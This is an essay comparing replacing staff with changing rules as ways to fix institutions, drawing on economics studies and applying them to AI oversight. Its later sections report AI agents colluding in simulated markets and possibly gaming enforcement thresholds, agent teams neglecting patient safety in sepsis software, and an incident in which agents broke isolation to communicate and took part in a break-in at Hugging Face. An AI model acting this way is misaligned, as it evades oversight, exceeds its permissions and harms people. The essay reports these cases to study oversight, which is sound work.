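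The study is good evidence against expecting a new chief executive to turn round a large hospital, but weaker evidence that anybody could run one. Hospitals presumably appoint experienced managers, and those who get a second hospital are unlikely to have failed badly at the first. If all the candidates are about equally good, replacing one with another will change little, even if an incompetent outsider would do serious damage. The chief executive of a frontier developer may also have more freedom than the head of a public hospital, in which case the choice of person would matter more.

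The Pendleton Act of 1883 tested better recruitment at the lower levels of the US customs service by requiring customhouses with 50 or more employees to choose staff by competitive exam. An early draft of Moreira and Pérez's *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices* compares changes in these customhouses with changes in those the law did not cover. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a boom in trade.

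Moreira and Pérez (2024) reported in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* that the exams brought in staff with better professional backgrounds and that turnover fell, but customhouses did not become significantly more cost-effective at collecting revenue. They attributed this largely to gaps in the reform. Customhouses had an incentive to hire more people into posts exempt from the exams, and did so. The law also did not change how top managers were appointed, although there was suggestive evidence that these managers affected performance.

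The customs study therefore does not clearly support either side. Better recruits did not noticeably improve results, but that may be because the reform had not reached the people who mattered most. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Moreira and Pérez considered other explanations. Their evidence went against the idea that the benefits needed at least ten years to appear. They found some signs that staff hired by exam worked less hard or were less responsive than those who owed their jobs to politicians, even though the Act did not give anyone tenure. They could measure only revenue per dollar spent, so they might have missed other improvements, such as fairer treatment of importers.

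### Why a new football manager seems to help

Sometimes replacing someone appears to solve a problem but contributes nothing. Football clubs usually sack a manager after a run of bad results, and results usually improve afterwards. Much of the improvement would have happened anyway because bad luck rarely lasts, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

If 100 equally good teams each have a 50% chance of winning any match, with no draws, about 17 of them will win three or fewer of their first ten matches through bad luck. Those 17 will average 2.6 wins. Over the next ten matches they would average five wins whether or not they sacked their managers, but if they did, the new managers would appear to have caused the improvement.

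A fair test compares teams that replaced their manager after a bad run with teams that had an equally bad run and kept theirs. If the teams that kept their manager average 5 wins and the teams with new managers average 5.5, the new managers have added half a win, and the rest of the improvement is regression to the mean.

Research by the economist Alex Farnell made this kind of comparison for professional football in four countries. It gave more weight to teams that kept their head coach but resembled those about to lose theirs, so that the two groups matched before the change. It found little or no benefit from changing coach, whether coaches left by choice or were forced out. There might be some longer-term benefit if the club then kept its new coach.

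Baseball provides some evidence that replacing the person in charge can help. In *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, Neil Paine looked at teams since the 1994 strike that changed managers before the hundredth game of the season. He used ratings of each team's strength to estimate how many games it would have won without the change, and found mild evidence that the change helped beyond regression to the mean. Some of that gain could have come from other changes, such as the return of injured players.

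The same caution applies to dismissals after an AI incident. A company that replaces its head of safety after its worst year should expect the next year to be better, even if the new head changes nothing.

### The beer game

Laboratory experiments can keep the structure fixed while changing the people, and the best-known example is a game about supplying beer. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next along the chain, deliveries take time, and players see only their own part of the chain. They all aim to meet demand at the lowest total cost. But a small change in what customers buy tends to cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

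A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose a retailer sells 4 cases a week, likes to end each week with 12 in stock, and waits three weeks for deliveries. Customers then start buying 8 a week. Every week the retailer orders what she has just sold, plus enough to bring her stock back to 12, but forgets the cases already on their way. Her orders go from 4 to 12, 16, 20, 16 and 8, and then she orders nothing for four weeks while her stock climbs to 32. The wholesaler sees orders rise fivefold and then stop, although customers' weekly purchases only doubled and then stayed the same.

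A retailer who remembered the cases on order would do much better. She would order 20 cases once, to refill both her stock and the deliveries in transit, and then 8 every week. Her stock would return to 12 and stay there. Even she has to place one unusually large order because of the delay, so replacing the player could remove most of the swing but not all of it.

Most people play like the forgetful retailer. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, described an experiment in which people managed a simulated supply chain of this kind. In the published version, he showed that a simple rule of thumb explained their orders well, and that "misperceptions of feedback" accounted for their poor performance. Above all, players gave too little weight to what they had ordered but not yet received.

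The swings also persist when players know more about demand. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how demand was distributed and removed the usual business causes of the problem, such as price changes and ordering in large batches, but the bullwhip effect still occurred.

These experiments support the claim that almost anyone will do badly in a structure with long delays and poor information, because almost everyone makes the same mistake in it. They don't show that structure alone determines the result, though they are sometimes read that way. A manager who sacked the forgetful retailer would probably hire someone who made the same mistake. Training the new retailer, or putting the number of cases on order at the top of the order form, seems more promising.

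Researchers can now replace all four players at once with AI agents. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews several experiments in which agents built on large language models placed the orders. Like people, the agents failed to count the supply line fully, which contributed to the bullwhip effect. Agents that negotiated with each other could reduce the effect, but negotiation also changes what each player knows, so this improvement does not show that a better player would succeed under the old rules.

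Other researchers give the players a larger role. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates shallow thinkers and deeper ones, who try to anticipate how their orders will affect the rest of the chain. It attributes the bullwhip effect to interactions between players who reason at these different levels. If that is right, how much one excellent player helps may depend on who fills the other three positions.

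AI agents can even add instability. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions can vary between runs even when demand and the state of the supply chain are the same. Replacing an agent with an exact copy could therefore make the results look better or worse by chance.

### What a failed replacement can prove

When a problem continues after an employer replaces the people blamed for it, the institution's design may be at fault. But the replacements may also have been no better, or the employer may have replaced too few people to make a difference.

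| Explanation | How the new people behave | What happens if the employer replaces more people |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is at fault | They start well, then come to resemble their predecessors | Little changes |
| The replacements are no better | They resemble their predecessors from the start | Little changes |
| The employer replaced too few | They stay better than their predecessors | Results improve roughly in proportion |

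Vaughan described the first pattern when she wrote that newcomers may object to a risky practice, then go along with it once they learn the reasoning behind it. Records of individual conduct over time would show whether this had happened. When a structure affects people immediately, as the beer game does, the first two explanations are hard to tell apart, and the employer would need to see how the same people perform under different rules.

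High turnover makes it implausible that Wells Fargo replaced too few branch staff, but the bank may well have replaced too few senior managers. In the customs service, the new recruits had better backgrounds, so the exams evidently changed who got the jobs, but they covered too few posts to rule out the third explanation. In the NHS study, by contrast, each new chief executive fully replaced the last. The result could mean that the hospital limits what any chief executive can do, or that the candidates were too similar for the choice to matter. Trying candidates from a much wider range of backgrounds would help to decide between these two explanations, but few hospitals would agree to do it.

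This would be easier to test with people who review AI output. A company with several review teams could move reviewers between them at random and plant known errors in the work. The company should look at who it hires if reviewers' detection rates stayed the same after the move, and at workload, tools and incentives if the rates shifted towards those of their new teams.

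## When has choosing better people improved results?

Economists who study people changing jobs have produced some of the best evidence that the choice of person can matter a great deal even when the rules stay the same. They use these moves as a substitute for an experiment, since few employers would move their staff around at random to learn whether the people or the posts matter more.

### How to separate the person from the place

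Suppose Anna buys paper for a school at 100 roubles a box, and Boris buys the same paper for a hospital at 120. Anna may be the better buyer, or suppliers may charge hospitals more. Now suppose Anna later buys for the hospital and pays 110. She pays 10 more there than she did at the school, so the hospital accounts for 10 of the original 20-rouble difference. Boris pays 10 more than she does at the same hospital, so he accounts for the other 10. With thousands of buyers, a regression does this calculation for everyone at once, provided that a chain of buyers moving between organizations links them.

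The method is reliable only if moves don't coincide with other changes that affect prices. If organisations replaced their buyers after an unlucky run of high prices, prices would have fallen anyway. Anna must also be about equally good everywhere. If she only moved to places that suited her, her record would exaggerate what she could do elsewhere. A buyer with few purchases can also look very good or very bad by luck, so researchers usually adjust estimates based on little data towards the average.

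Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, applied the method to 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Procurement officers bought standard goods through online auctions under national rules. They apparently earned a flat salary, and their main task was to pay as little as possible for the goods. On average, each officer worked with about five organisations, and each organisation worked with about five officers.

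The researchers rated each officer on purchases for other organisations, then tracked prices when an organisation switched officers. Prices fell by 18% on average when an organisation moved from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best. The fall came at the time of the switch and not before it, and switches in the opposite direction raised prices by a similar amount. This symmetry suggests that officers were not simply moving to places that suited them, because good matches would have made the price cuts larger than the rises.

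Procurement officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices for the same kind of item, and each accounted for roughly half of that. If the worst quarter of officers had bought as well as an officer at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved 4.6% of its procurement spending. Raising the worst organisations to the same standard as well would have brought the saving to 12 to 14%, based on the paper's two estimates. This seems to favour fixing organisations, although an organisation's effect on prices includes the quality of its managers as well as its procedures.

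The better officers attracted more bidders and let more of them compete. By contrast, one officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a supplier whose application left out the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid less than 10% below the maximum price. Officers who paid low prices also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns, so they were not saving money by buying badly. Measures of corruption in Russian regions predicted very little about which officers were effective.

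Best and colleagues also found that the same rule worked differently depending on who applied it. For parts of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers of certain goods by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign products. Prices fell by 12% where the least effective quarter of officials ran the auctions, but by only 0.7% for the most effective quarter. In the study's model, weak officials attract so few bidders that favouring local firms brings in new competition, whereas strong officials already have plenty. Best and colleagues conclude that governments can fit their policies to the staff they have, which is often easier than improving the staff. This is a good argument for changing the rules, even though the study also shows how much individuals matter.

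### Managers who change an office

In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) followed managers as they rotated between offices of Italy's social security agency. A manager one standard deviation more talented raised an office's productivity by 10%. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a typical manager and one better than 84% of the others.

The productivity gain came mainly from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. Fenizia measured productivity as an office's output divided by its full-time staff, so an office can improve by doing the same work with fewer people. If 20 people process 2,000 claims a month and two retire, productivity rises by 11% as long as the other 18 still process all 2,000. Good managers therefore seem to have raised productivity partly by changing who else worked in the office, even though public managers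 have limited power to fire, promote or pay for performance, as Fenizia noted in a presentation.

Organisations can get some of this benefit without hiring anyone. Fenizia's estimates supported assigning the better managers to the largest and most productive offices, where they would affect more work. Similarly, a company with one outstanding head of review could put that person in charge of the team that checks the most consequential AI output.

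### Leaders who died in office

National leaders do not move from one country to another, so *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses deaths in office to separate a leader's effect on growth from the country's. It studies 57 leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compares average economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. It leaves out assassinations, which might have had economic causes. Comparing growth before and after elections would mislead, because voters are more likely to remove a government during a recession, and growth tends to recover after a recession whoever is in office.

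Average growth was almost the same before and after leaders died. Leaders could still matter, because good leaders die as well as bad ones, and the gains and losses could cancel out. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction.

Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation, σ, of about 6 percentage points. If leaders had no effect, the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2σ²/5. Differences between leaders add 2θ²(1 − ρ) to this, where θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader one standard deviation better, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. Dividing the total by the variance expected from chance gives

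J = 1 + 5θ²(1 − ρ)/σ².

Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office. The variance of the change in growth was an estimated 1.31 times what would be expected if leaders had no effect. If the quality of successive leaders is unrelated, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years that would make a country about 16% richer, a very large effect for one person.

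Leaders had a detectable effect on economic growth only in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. China, for example, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year afterwards. The effect was particularly strong for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. These results give some statistical support to Hume's claim that absolute governments depend heavily on who governs.

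Jones and Olken think constraints on power probably explain the difference, but they acknowledge that democracies also choose and remove their leaders differently. Their test can miss the effect of leaders who resemble their predecessors. If elections tend to produce leaders of similar quality, ρ is close to 1 and J barely rises above 1, however much each leader matters. The difference could therefore arise because democracies limit what leaders can do or because they keep out unusually good or bad leaders.

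Changing leaders often made a big difference, but the average change was almost zero, and both findings are equally important for anyone hoping to fix an organisation by replacing its head. The researchers could not predict from the old leader's age or time in office whether a change would help or harm. Their test also doesn't identify the good leaders. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, addressed that problem by estimating the value added by every national leader since 1950.

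### Hiring hospital directors by open competition

Chile offers a more direct test of whether an employer can pick better people in advance. After a scandal in 2003 over illegal payments to senior officials, its Congress changed how the state appointed top managers. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied the effect on the directors of public hospitals. Previously, a superior official simply chose the director. Under the new system, the government advertised the post, an outside recruitment firm graded the applicants, and a committee interviewed the best and shortlisted three, from whom the superior official chose. Directors' pay also rose by about 25%.

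Of the 182 hospitals in the study, 88 adopted the system at various times between 2005 and 2019, so Muñoz and Otero could compare each with hospitals that had not adopted it. Death rates in the adopting hospitals fell by about 8% over the next three years, or two deaths per 1,000 patients. The fall probably did not come from hospitals turning away their sickest patients, because Chile's rules left public hospitals little room to do so, and deaths did not rise at home or in neighbouring hospitals.

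The pay rise complicates the result, because the existing directors might also have worked harder for more money. Muñoz and Otero found several signs that they would not have. Hospitals that used the new process but reappointed their existing director did not improve, though there were few such cases. A later pay rise that went only to directors who were doctors had no discernible effect on their performance. Some pay depended on performance, but directors could easily manipulate the targets, and most met them. Turnover alone did not explain the improvement either, since changes of director before the reform had no such effect.

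The reform did change the kind of person who got the job. In 2004, 99% of directors were doctors, because a strong norm reserved the post for them. The reform raised the share of directors with management training by 36 percentage points, and some of these directors were also doctors. Death rates fell by about 9% in hospitals that appointed someone with this training, while the effect in the others was too small to distinguish from zero. The training may not have caused the improvement, since better managers may be more likely to study management. Higher pay may also have attracted better applicants. Muñoz and Otero had no data on who applied before the reform, so they could not separate the effect of higher pay on applicants from the effect of the competition.

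Changing the chief executive seemed to make little difference in English hospitals. Local boards recruited chief executives without strict criteria, and only about a quarter had postgraduate management training. England may have been moving similar people between hospitals, whereas Chile had qualified candidates it had previously overlooked.

### Why removing weak teachers helped in Washington

In 2009, the school district in Washington, DC, introduced a system called IMPACT to improve its staff by identifying who was doing badly. It rated teachers using their pupils' test results and lesson observations by expert teachers and administrators. Teachers with high ratings could earn large bonuses, and those with low ratings could lose their jobs.

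Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, estimated how pupils' scores changed when teachers in Washington, DC's public schools left and were replaced. On average, maths scores rose by 0.08 standard deviations. When a low-rated teacher had been pushed out, scores rose by 0.21 in maths and 0.14 in reading. The maths gain would move an average pupil to about the 58th percentile. When other teachers left, results typically got worse, although that estimate was not statistically significant.

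James and Wyckoff, in *Teacher Evaluation and Teacher Turnover*, found little sign that Washington's strict evaluation system drove away good teachers, who can find other jobs more easily. The more effective teachers left relatively rarely, and those who did seldom gave the evaluation system as a reason.

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states made similar reforms to teacher evaluation, partly to compete for $4.35 billion in federal grants. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used the different starting dates to estimate the reforms' effect and found none on average. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.015 standard deviations in maths or one percentage point in high school graduation.

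The most obvious difference from Washington is that schools nationally rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory and rarely dismissed anyone for poor performance. If a district replaced 1% of its teachers in a year and each new teacher raised their pupils' scores by 0.21 standard deviations, the average across all pupils would rise by only about 0.002 standard deviations, which would be almost impossible to detect. The national result is therefore weak evidence against replacing bad teachers.

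The teacher evaluation reforms mainly show how hard it is to identify and replace weak teachers. Washington, D.C. used expert observers, but most districts relied on principals, many of whom lacked the time or subject knowledge to judge every teacher well. Some states changed their rules on paper to win grants and did little else. Unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states. Dismissing a weak teacher helps only if the district can find a better one, which is much easier in some places than in others.

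Pay may have mattered too. Washington offered large rewards to its best teachers, while the national reforms made teachers feel less secure and less satisfied without generally raising pay. Someone choosing a career could reasonably have concluded that teaching had become riskier for the same money. Earlier research cited by Bleiberg and colleagues found that the reforms reduced the supply of new teachers, although a larger share of those who entered had attended competitive universities.

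States whose rules contained more of the recommended features did no better than the others. The National Council on Teacher Quality had described a small group of states and districts, including Dallas and Denver, as exemplary. These places showed signs of improvement, with scores rising by about 0.09 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 in English. But the council had chosen them partly because their results were good, so these figures probably overstate what another district would gain by copying them.

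### Who answers the advertisement

Employers can choose only from the people who apply. In Besley's model, higher pay improves the pool of candidates unless public-spirited people would have applied anyway. Field experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia have tested versions of this idea.

In a Mexican government recruitment drive, researchers randomly assigned different salary offers to different recruitment sites. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reported that higher pay attracted abler applicants, who were no less inclined towards public service.

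In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) studied the recruitment of village health promoters for a new post in Uganda. When people expected higher earnings, more of them applied, but the most public-spirited were less likely to apply because they took the money as a sign that the job did less for the community. This was a loss, since public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

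In Zambia, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the recruitment posters for community health workers but kept the job the same, so any difference in results would come from who was hired. Some posters emphasised career prospects, and others emphasised service to the community. Their paper, *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, reports that the career posters attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but the recruiters hired the most able of them, who were as public-spirited as recruits elsewhere. These workers provided more services, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

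Deserranno's explanation depends on applicants knowing so little about the job that they guess what it is like from the pay. That could easily be true of applicants for new posts such as AI auditor. An employer that raised the salary might also want to explain the public purpose of the work, then screen applicants for both ability and motivation.

### Replacing everyone at once

Georgia replaced staff much more drastically in 2004, when its government dismissed the traffic police, who were notorious for taking bribes. It hired a new patrol force, paid its officers much more, and enforced the rules against bribery. Bribe-taking fell sharply. The case supports higher pay and stricter enforcement just as well as it supports clearing out a failing organisation, which is what people often cite it for. If Georgia had kept some of the old officers on the new terms, researchers could have compared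 them with the recruits, much as Muñoz and Otero looked at the directors whom Chilean hospitals reappointed.

Replacing many people also disrupts the work. In Brazil, school heads and teachers are often replaced when the mayor's office changes party. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party. There was no such difference in schools that the municipality did not control, which suggests that turnover among municipal staff caused the lower scores.

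Turnover in Washington's schools helped because the people who left included many of the weakest. In Brazil, the timing of turnover depended on who had won an election. Some of the benefit of Chile's new hospital directors may have come from keeping staff, since fewer doctors left after the reform. A company that dismisses a whole safety team after an incident should therefore expect some loss from the disruption, and needs good reason to think the new team will be enough of an improvement to outweigh it.

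### What the successful cases had in common

The clearest successes came where someone could measure performance, using the prices Russian officers paid for standard items, the number of claims Italian offices processed, or the deaths Chilean hospitals recorded. This is partly because economists cannot estimate a person's effect on a result that nobody records. The evidence is therefore thinnest for posts whose holders are hard to monitor, which is where Mansbridge thought selection most useful. A frontier developer's chief executive might go several years without a serious accident through caution or luck, and a board hiring on that record would struggle to tell which.

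The employer also needs access to better candidates. Chile found trained managers when it opened the competition to people the old norm had excluded. Many American school districts had no comparable supply of teachers, and a regulator looking for specialists in the most capable AI models may face a similar shortage. Better advertising and pay can attract more applicants, but the experiment in Uganda shows that they can also deter some of the people an employer most wants.

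Finally, better people can improve results only if they have enough discretion to do the job differently. Russian officers could decide which specifications to demand and which bidders to admit, and Chilean directors controlled staffing and other resources. By contrast, the Pendleton Act's exams did not apply to the customhouses' top managers, who presumably had the most discretion. A reviewer who can stop an AI release and order more tests has more opportunity to use good judgment than one who can only comment on the release.

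Discretion increases the damage from a bad appointment too. The autocrats in Jones and Olken's study had large effects on growth, both good and bad, and their countries had few ways to correct a poor choice. A board that gives an able chief executive wide powers over the release of AI models takes a similar risk unless it can withdraw those powers.

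## What changes when the rules change and the people stay?

Studies of people who change jobs keep the rules fixed and vary the person, but several experiments have changed the rules for people already doing the work. If those people's results improve, better recruitment cannot be the reason. The most useful of these experiments changed the rules for auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Gujarat's auditors

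Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer might hire a firm to check its safety claims. Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, but a factory that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the next year. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

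In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to come under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

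The researchers also sent engineers to some factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in the air, and put 73% of them just below it, but the engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%.

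Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the change was not just a matter of honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The study compared firms rather than individuals, however, so a firm could still have sent its more careful staff to the factories where someone might check. When Duflo and colleagues measured the gap between each reading and its back-check, the estimated improvement within firms was still large but not statistically significant.

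Factories under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably led the dirtiest factories to cut pollution because those factories had reason to fear the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

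The experiment cannot show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each part needs the others. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since auditors' pollution readings jumped when it began. The package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of perhaps $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions.

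Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt, and Duflo and colleagues note that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to issue new guidelines in January 2015. The guidelines included random assignment, an end to fee negotiations, and random checks, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

### Officials who know an audit is coming

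In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. The villages heard this after the government had awarded the money, so the threat could not influence which projects were funded.

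To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads to see how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 20%.

A lot of money still went missing despite the audits because auditors rarely had enough evidence to prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly poor procedure, such as a lack of receipts. Audits appeared to work best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that they would reduce missing spending in those villages to about 6%.

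An audit can also change who holds office, if voters remove the officials it exposes. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), the economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan tried to separate this effect from deterrence. Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, and some were chosen more than once, so the economists could compare places that had been audited before with places that had not. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8%.

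They then estimated a model of the kind Besley uses, in which mayors differ and voters can replace them. Most of the reduction came from mayors fearing consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Getting better mayors into office contributed much less. This split depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8% figure, but it fits Olken's finding that officials steal less when they expect scrutiny.

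### Reports that carry no penalty

Audits and penalties work less well for honest mistakes, because the person who made the mistake often knows the most about it and has good reason to keep quiet. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

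The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has therefore collected the reports since 1976, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

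Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. The regulator does not use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people with another violation in the past five years.

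NASA's analysts read the reports and may call the reporter for details before deleting the name. If several pilots have misread the same chart, for example, the analysts can alert the organisation that publishes it. They cannot order a correction, but other crews can learn about the hazard in the meantime from the reports NASA publishes in a database and a newsletter. Alerting the publisher can get the chart corrected, which disciplining the pilots alone would not do.

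The evidence that the system works is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody has randomly assigned pilots to a reporting system. The number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is either, since a rise may only mean that more people are willing to report. The system also depends on people wanting to prevent accidents, so it would have done little about Gujarat's auditors, who knew their readings were false. It seems a better model for cases where a reviewer approves faulty AI-written code by mistake and notices a week later.

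### Teams of identical agents

Experiments with people can make two groups similar on average, but not identical. Researchers who work with AI agents can run copies of one model under different rules, so the groups they compare have identical members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used this method with five of Anthropic's Claude models to study why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent working alone.

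In one task, agents had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

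In some runs, a single agent wrote all the software. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, all copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to notice that it would miss patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Each agent had its own part to write, and none was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

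The researchers then changed the team's rules in several ways. In one version, they made a coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In another, the manager had to write a document setting out what safety required before dividing up the work. The table compares some of these arrangements with the ordinary team, using averages across the five models. The last column estimates how much of each gain came from agents testing the software, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

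| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The document seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, so the lead's advantage came from more than a reminder to care about safety.

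The arrangements ranked similarly on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The safety lead and document together again worked most reliably, but failures to test, notice problems and fix them explained less of the gap than in the first task.

The results also partly support people who stress the choice of operator. Under the same team rules, the loss of safety on the sepsis task ranged from about one percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 59 for Mythos Preview. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest loss of the five models. A company could not have identified the best model for its team by testing each one alone, or by testing teams on a different task.

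### Written principles and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced rules with a written ban. Two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. Each agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Agents in this kind of market can learn to divide it, with each firm concentrating on one product, which keeps competition low and profits high.

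In the first version, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written "constitution" that forbade collusion. The third added a program that monitored how much each firm produced and how concentrated the market had become. Each round, it sent the agents their current status, and it punished signs of collusion with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary ban from the market.

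Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. Each version had 90 runs, using three models in different pairings, and enforcement reduced average collusion in every pairing. The ban had no reliable effect, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with the ban than without it. Gujarat's old rules had a similar weakness, because dishonest auditors could lose their licence but their readings were rarely checked.

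Enforcement worked largely through actual punishment. The program issued 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents had usually shown signs of collusion before they changed course. For Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, as in the example of the 100 overseers, deterrence requires an expected penalty at least as large as what an agent gains by colluding.

The experiment's measure of success has a serious problem. The program imposed penalties based on market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two quantities to score collusion. Agents that learned to stay just inside the penalty thresholds would have looked more competitive than they were. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Total profits were 16% lower with enforcement than without rules, which would fit a real fall in collusion, but the fines may account for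 some of the difference.

Both experiments used AI agents, and the results may not carry over to people. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, favours such experiments, in which matched groups of agents work under different rules, but warns that agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. He also warns that anyone can copy or replace them, which weakens the reputations and mutual obligations that many human institutions rely on. A human safety lead might worry about annoying colleagues or losing a promotion. An experiment on a team of identical copies also cannot show how much a company's choice of lead matters.

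Agents can also develop practices that nobody designed. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation on OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began dividing up tasks. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to get information about the tests. Human staff work around official procedures too, so anyone comparing two sets of rules needs to check what people or agents do under each.

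### When rules weaken good motives

Crowding out is the most troubling objection to relying on incentives, because it implies that a safeguard could make conduct worse. *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, gives the standard example. Some day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections rose, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting seem to have treated the fine as the price of an extra service.

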